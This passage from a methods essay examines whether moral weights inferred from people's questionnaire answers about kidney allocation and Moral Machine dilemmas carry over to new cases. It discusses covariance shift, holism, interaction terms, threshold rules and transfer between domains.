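Suppose a person gives a weight of 1.0 to each decade of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent, as in the running example. In a researcher's questionnaire, the two patients typically differ by about a decade of life gained. They differ by one dependent in one question out of 20 and have the same number in the rest. The researcher infers a weight of 1.1 for each feature, so the errors are 0.1 for decades and 0.6 for dependents.

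In any question, the error in the estimated value difference is 0.1 times the difference in decades plus 0.6 times the difference in dependents. If these two differences average zero and vary independently, then

expected squared error = 0.1² × (variance of the difference in decades) + 0.6² × (variance of the difference in dependents)

Now suppose the researcher applies the weights to new cases in which one patient always has one more dependent than the other.

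| | Questionnaire | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the difference in decades | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the difference in dependents | 0.05 | 1 |
| Expected squared error in value | 0.028 | 0.37 |
| Cases where the inferred weights favor the wrong patient | 0.7% | 15% |

The same weights have an expected squared error thirteen times as large in the new cases, and they favor the wrong patient twenty times as often. The last row assumes the differences in decades are normally distributed. A test on held-out questions from the original questionnaire would not have revealed these increases.

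For any number of features, the expected squared error is e · Σe, where e lists the weight errors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the new cases. If two features vary together, errors of opposite sign in their weights partly cancel, so weights learned from collinear features can predict well until the features stop varying together in new cases.

Weight errors also tend to be largest for the features that the questionnaire varied least. Of 400 questions of the kind above, only 20 provide any information about the weight on dependents. The earlier formula for the best possible precision gives a standard error of at least 0.10 for the weight on a decade and 0.45 for the weight on a dependent. The expected squared error is then at least 0.02 on similar questions and 0.21 on the new cases. Reducing it to 0.02 on the new cases would take about 4,200 answers to the old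 questionnaire, but only 400 to one that varied dependents as much as the new cases do.

A researcher can calculate Σ before asking anyone a question, because it depends only on the cases. For kidney allocation, the researcher could calculate it from records of patients who compete for the same organs.

### When a feature's importance depends on the situation

The formula assumes that the person's true weights are the same in the new cases. Many philosophers think the weight of a moral consideration can change from case to case. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized arguments that compare two cases differing in one factor and draw a general conclusion about how much that factor matters.

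In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) illustrates the criticism with an argument by James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him drown. Neither man seems morally worse than the other. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia. According to Kagan, the argument covertly assumes that each factor contributes the same amount in every case.

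A researcher who infers a weight from one set of dilemmas and applies it to another assumes that the weight stays the same. Keswani and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on adaptive questions, draw two objections from Kagan. The moral status of an act may not be the sum of the weights of its features, and a feature's weight may depend on which other features are present.

Brown also discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are not. Someone who holds this view might value the four possible situations like this:

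| | Happy | Unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous person | 3 | 1 |
| Person who is not virtuous | −1 | 0 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 1 in the second. A researcher who asked only about virtuous people would infer a weight of 2 for happiness, and one who asked equally often about both kinds of people would infer the average, 0.5. Both weights are positive, so both wrongly imply that this person thinks it is better for someone who is not virtuous to be happy.

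The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls the view that a consideration has the same force everywhere *atomism*, and the denial of this view *holism*. It lists Jonathan Dancy's examples in support of holism. A promise normally gives you a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but not if the activity is humiliating people. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason to help if nobody else is around.

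These claims are about morality, but people who agree with them will answer questionnaires in ways that no fixed set of weights fits. In the bombing dilemmas studied by Guzmán and colleagues, for example, most participants gave different answers when they learned that the soldiers had volunteered or that the civilians had supported the war.

### What it costs to include interactions

A researcher can keep the model additive by treating the combination as a separate feature, whose weight is called an *interaction term*. In the happiness example, the researcher can give a weight of −1 to being happy, 1 to being virtuous and 3 to being both. A virtuous, happy person then scores −1 + 1 + 3 = 3, and the other three situations also get the right values.

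Brown defends a very general version of this reply. He starts with the simplest additive rule, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This rule counts anything X and Y have in common twice. If X and Y are the same, it says that X is worth twice as much as itself, so everything must be worth zero. Brown therefore replaces it with

value of (X and Y) = value of X + value of (Y if X)

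Here "Y if X" is false only when X is true and Y is false. "Happy if virtuous" and "happy if not virtuous" are different parts of a situation and can have different values, so the Kantian view is additive after all. Brown shows that nearly any way of valuing whole situations has an additive counterpart of this kind.

Brown's construction preserves additivity but doesn't help a researcher predict new choices. It has as many basic parts as whole situations, so assigning a value to each part is no simpler than assigning one to each situation. A researcher who learns someone's values in some situations therefore can't infer their values in the rest. Weights carry over only if a few of them cover many situations, and each interaction term makes this less true.

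The number of weights rises quickly with the number of features:

| Features | Weights without interactions | With every pair | With every pair and triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 92 |
| 15 | 15 | 120 | 575 |

According to the earlier results, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Adding a weight for every pair of five features raises the number of weights from 5 to 15, so about three times as many answers are needed.

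Testing even one interaction takes many more answers from a single person. Suppose a researcher suspects that dependents matter more when both patients are young, and makes both patients young in half the questions. Only half the answers then help estimate the weight on dependents in each situation, so keeping the original precision in both takes twice as many answers. If five yes-or-no circumstances could all matter in combination, it takes 32 times as many. Just detecting a difference of 0.5 in the weight between young and old patients takes at least 500 answers, as many as detecting a change of that size over time.

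The researcher could leave interactions out and accept some error. In the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues, the inferred weights predicted choices less accurately as the simulated people used more interactions.

Another option is to limit where the weights apply. Under Chris Tucker's principle of *Restricted Addition*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasons add up as long as they don't overlap, none derives from another, and the background circumstances that switch reasons on or off or change their strength stay fixed. For example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Both matter only because they affect how unpleasant the run would be, so a model should count unpleasantness instead. In *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022), Tucker argues that reasons can be weighed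 on a scale even if their weights depend on context.

If a person's judgments follow Restricted Addition, their weights carry over between cases that share the relevant circumstances. A researcher could then fit weights on some freely made promises and apply them to others, but not to coerced promises. *Particularism* is the least favorable possibility. It holds that no finite set of principles captures how reasons depend on context. If that were true of someone's judgments, no finite list of interaction terms could fully describe them.

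Ignoring context can reverse a person's apparent preference. Suppose someone rates two policies from 0 to 10, once for emergencies and once for ordinary times.

| | Emergencies | Ordinary times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy X | 9 | 3 |
| Policy Y | 8 | 2 |

The person prefers X to Y both in ordinary times and in emergencies. But if nine of ten questions about X concern ordinary times and nine of ten questions about Y concern emergencies, X averages 3.6 and Y averages 7.4. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a related result, that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle. This principle requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it.

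### Rules that look like weights

A weighted sum can also predict a person's questionnaire answers well by approximating a different method that the person actually uses to decide. Keswani and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 20 kidney interviews, in which each participant chose between patients three times and explained why.

The interviewers built the first comparison separately for each participant, using two features the participant had called relevant. Each feature favored a different patient, and everything else was equal. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because people in earlier work had often changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

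Ten of the 20 participants used a threshold or treated a feature in some other nonlinear way. Some ignored a feature if the patients differed only slightly on it. One set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life gained. Others counted how many features favored each patient. Some thresholds came from the interview itself. The interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then treated waiting time as important only within that range. Someone who had not heard this figure might have used another threshold or none.

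Rules like these can mislead a researcher when the cases change. One participant said that years of life came first, and that dependents mattered "only if the first factor is close". Suppose this person considers any difference under five years close. If the patients in a questionnaire always differ by ten years or more, dependents will appear to count for nothing. But if the patients in later cases differ by two years, the person will choose based on dependents every time.

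The same rule can produce choices that no set of weights fits:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

The person picks B over A and C over B, because in each pair the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they pick A over C, because a gap of eight years is not close. No model that gives each patient a score can reproduce all three choices, since it would have to rank B above A, C above B and A above C. Cycles like this may be rare in practice, since all 28 people tested in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* made choices compatible with a single ranking plus noise.

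Some of the interview evidence is also compatible with fixed weights. One participant said they gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. Even with a constant weight, waiting time would decide more choices between patients who are otherwise similar, so the participant may have been describing that effect. When the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many chose the one about giving features weights and adding them up, although they could say only which weights were larger. Three choices per person are too few to check whether anyone followed the rule they described.

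Participants' doubts and changes of mind also make it harder to apply their answers to new scenarios. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. While discussing a feature, four changed their minds about whether it was relevant. One first said that working hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant. A weight for working hours inferred from that participant's choice would not carry over to cases that describe quality of life directly.

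The flexible model by Cousins and colleagues can learn some of these rules because it simplifies each feature before comparing patients. They derive the model's form from a few assumptions about choice. The main assumption is that the effect of changing two features together can be worked out from the effects of changing each alone, though they relax this when one feature affects how much another matters.

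The model predicted 89% of the choices made by five simulated people who used rules, compared with 85% for an ordinary weighted sum and 82% for a decision tree. It hardly improved predictions for real people, perhaps because they rely less on such rules or because choices about randomly generated patients seldom reveal them.

A more flexible model helps with new cases only if the questionnaire covered the relevant range. Suppose someone gives 0.1 to each year and 0.5 to having dependents, regardless of how many. If every patient in the questionnaire has either no dependents or one, a weighted sum fits this person perfectly. Now suppose a new case has one patient with one dependent and another with four dependents, and the first would gain ten more years than the second. The person picks the first patient 73% of the time, but the weighted sum predicts 38%, because it adds 0.5 for each of the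 three additional dependents. A more flexible model could represent the person's rule but couldn't learn it from these answers, because no patient in the questionnaire had more than one dependent.

### Finding features the researcher missed

Researchers can use data from many people to discover which features and interactions matter. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), using 15 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. Their starting model had a weight for each of the 20 kinds of character, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of choices. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%, which showed that the simpler model missed some predictable patterns in the choices.

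Testing every possible interaction was impractical because there are over 11,000 three-way combinations alone, so the researchers looked at the dilemmas where the simple model disagreed most with the neural network. The simple model's disagreements with the raw data were less useful because the largest ones often came from noise. For example, in one dilemma, over 99% of 649 people appeared to choose to kill four humans to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% made that choice.

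The simple model's predictions differed most from the network's when humans were crossing illegally and animals legally. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together could outweigh the difference in value between a human and an animal, but most people saved the human anyway. The researchers added a feature for choices between humans and animals, then further contrasts and combinations of them. The final model matched the network's 76.8%.

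One effect they found directly illustrates Kagan's point. In one scenario, people chose between saving a girl and saving an old woman. In another, each of the two was accompanied by another woman. If people added up the characters' values and applied a single penalty to a group crossing illegally, the two extra women would cancel out and the choices would stay the same. Adding the women made little difference when the girl's group was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save the girl if a woman was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, for breaking a traffic rule. In a follow-up experiment, they found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they expected one. A supporter of additive models could reply that the model is missing a feature, the number of adults crossing illegally.

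These results describe pooled choices, and pooling can create interactions that no individual has. Suppose half the population gives one feature a weight of 2 and ignores another, and the other half does the reverse. With either feature alone, 69% of people pick the option. With both, 83% would pick it if everyone had the same weights, but 88% actually do, so the features seem to reinforce each other even though each person just adds up their own weights.

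Differences in people's weights alone can't explain the effect of the extra women. If everyone followed the additive model with a single penalty per group, the women would cancel out for each person, whatever their weights. At least some people must therefore depart from that model, but the pooled data don't show which people or by how much.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) look for the circumstances that change how people judge an action. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for one's own benefit, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by choosing blame, support or neutral.

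The method groups scenarios about the same action if people judged them similarly. A language model then lists circumstances that distinguish the groups, such as an armed attacker or a patient's explicit consent, and the method learns how strongly each circumstance points to each group. It uses these circumstances to predict how people will judge a scenario.

The predictions matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when language models judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third of the time, so the direct judgments were a weak baseline. The majority judgment is also uncertain, because only about 17 people judged each scenario. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn at night, and the reported percentages correspond to ten people supporting him, four staying neutral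 and three blaming him.

This method also predicts a group's judgment, so it would predict that even the three people who blamed the farmer supported him. For an individual, its main use would be to help choose which circumstances to ask about. A researcher who learned from group data that explicit consent matters in euthanasia could include that one interaction in a personal questionnaire and leave out hundreds of others.

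When a language model applies someone's values to a new scenario, the context may also shift the model's own judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that changing the context of a dilemma usually makes models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Adding consequences that favor breaking the rule had the largest average effect, followed by emotional and relational details. These figures describe the models' own choices, and a person's choices might shift by a different amount or not at all.

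### From one kind of decision to another

The kidney studies and the Moral Machine each cover one kind of hypothetical decision. High accuracy in one doesn't show that a person's weights would predict their choices in the other, or what they would do if a real patient's life depended on the answer.

A researcher could test whether weights carry over by estimating a person's weights in one domain and using them to predict that person's choices in another. The two domains would need some features in common. A weight on a patient's dependents could carry over from allocating kidneys to allocating hearts, but it has no direct meaning for an assistant deciding whether to share a friend's address. To cover both kinds of choice, the researcher would need broader features, such as harm or dishonesty, and would have to decide how much of each feature an option contains.

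A comparison of survey choices with real ones should use tradeoff ratios as well as predicted probabilities, because people may choose more or less consistently when the stakes are real. If only a person's consistency changes, the survey weights still show which option they value more, but give the wrong probability that they will choose it.

Weights from an old domain can reduce the number of questions needed in a new one, even if weights shift between domains. Suppose a researcher knows a person's weight in the old domain exactly, and weights typically shift by t between the two domains. The old weight then has a typical error of t in the new domain. The best possible estimate from n new answers has a standard error of 2/√n, so the old weight is as accurate as the best estimate from 4/t² new answers.

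| Typical shift in a weight | New answers that the old weight replaces |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |

The size of the shift between domains is hard to measure in one person, but a researcher can estimate it for a population by asking a sample of people about both. For a new person, the weight inferred from the old domain can then replace the population average in the shrinkage formula, and the estimate moves away from that weight as the person answers questions in the new domain.
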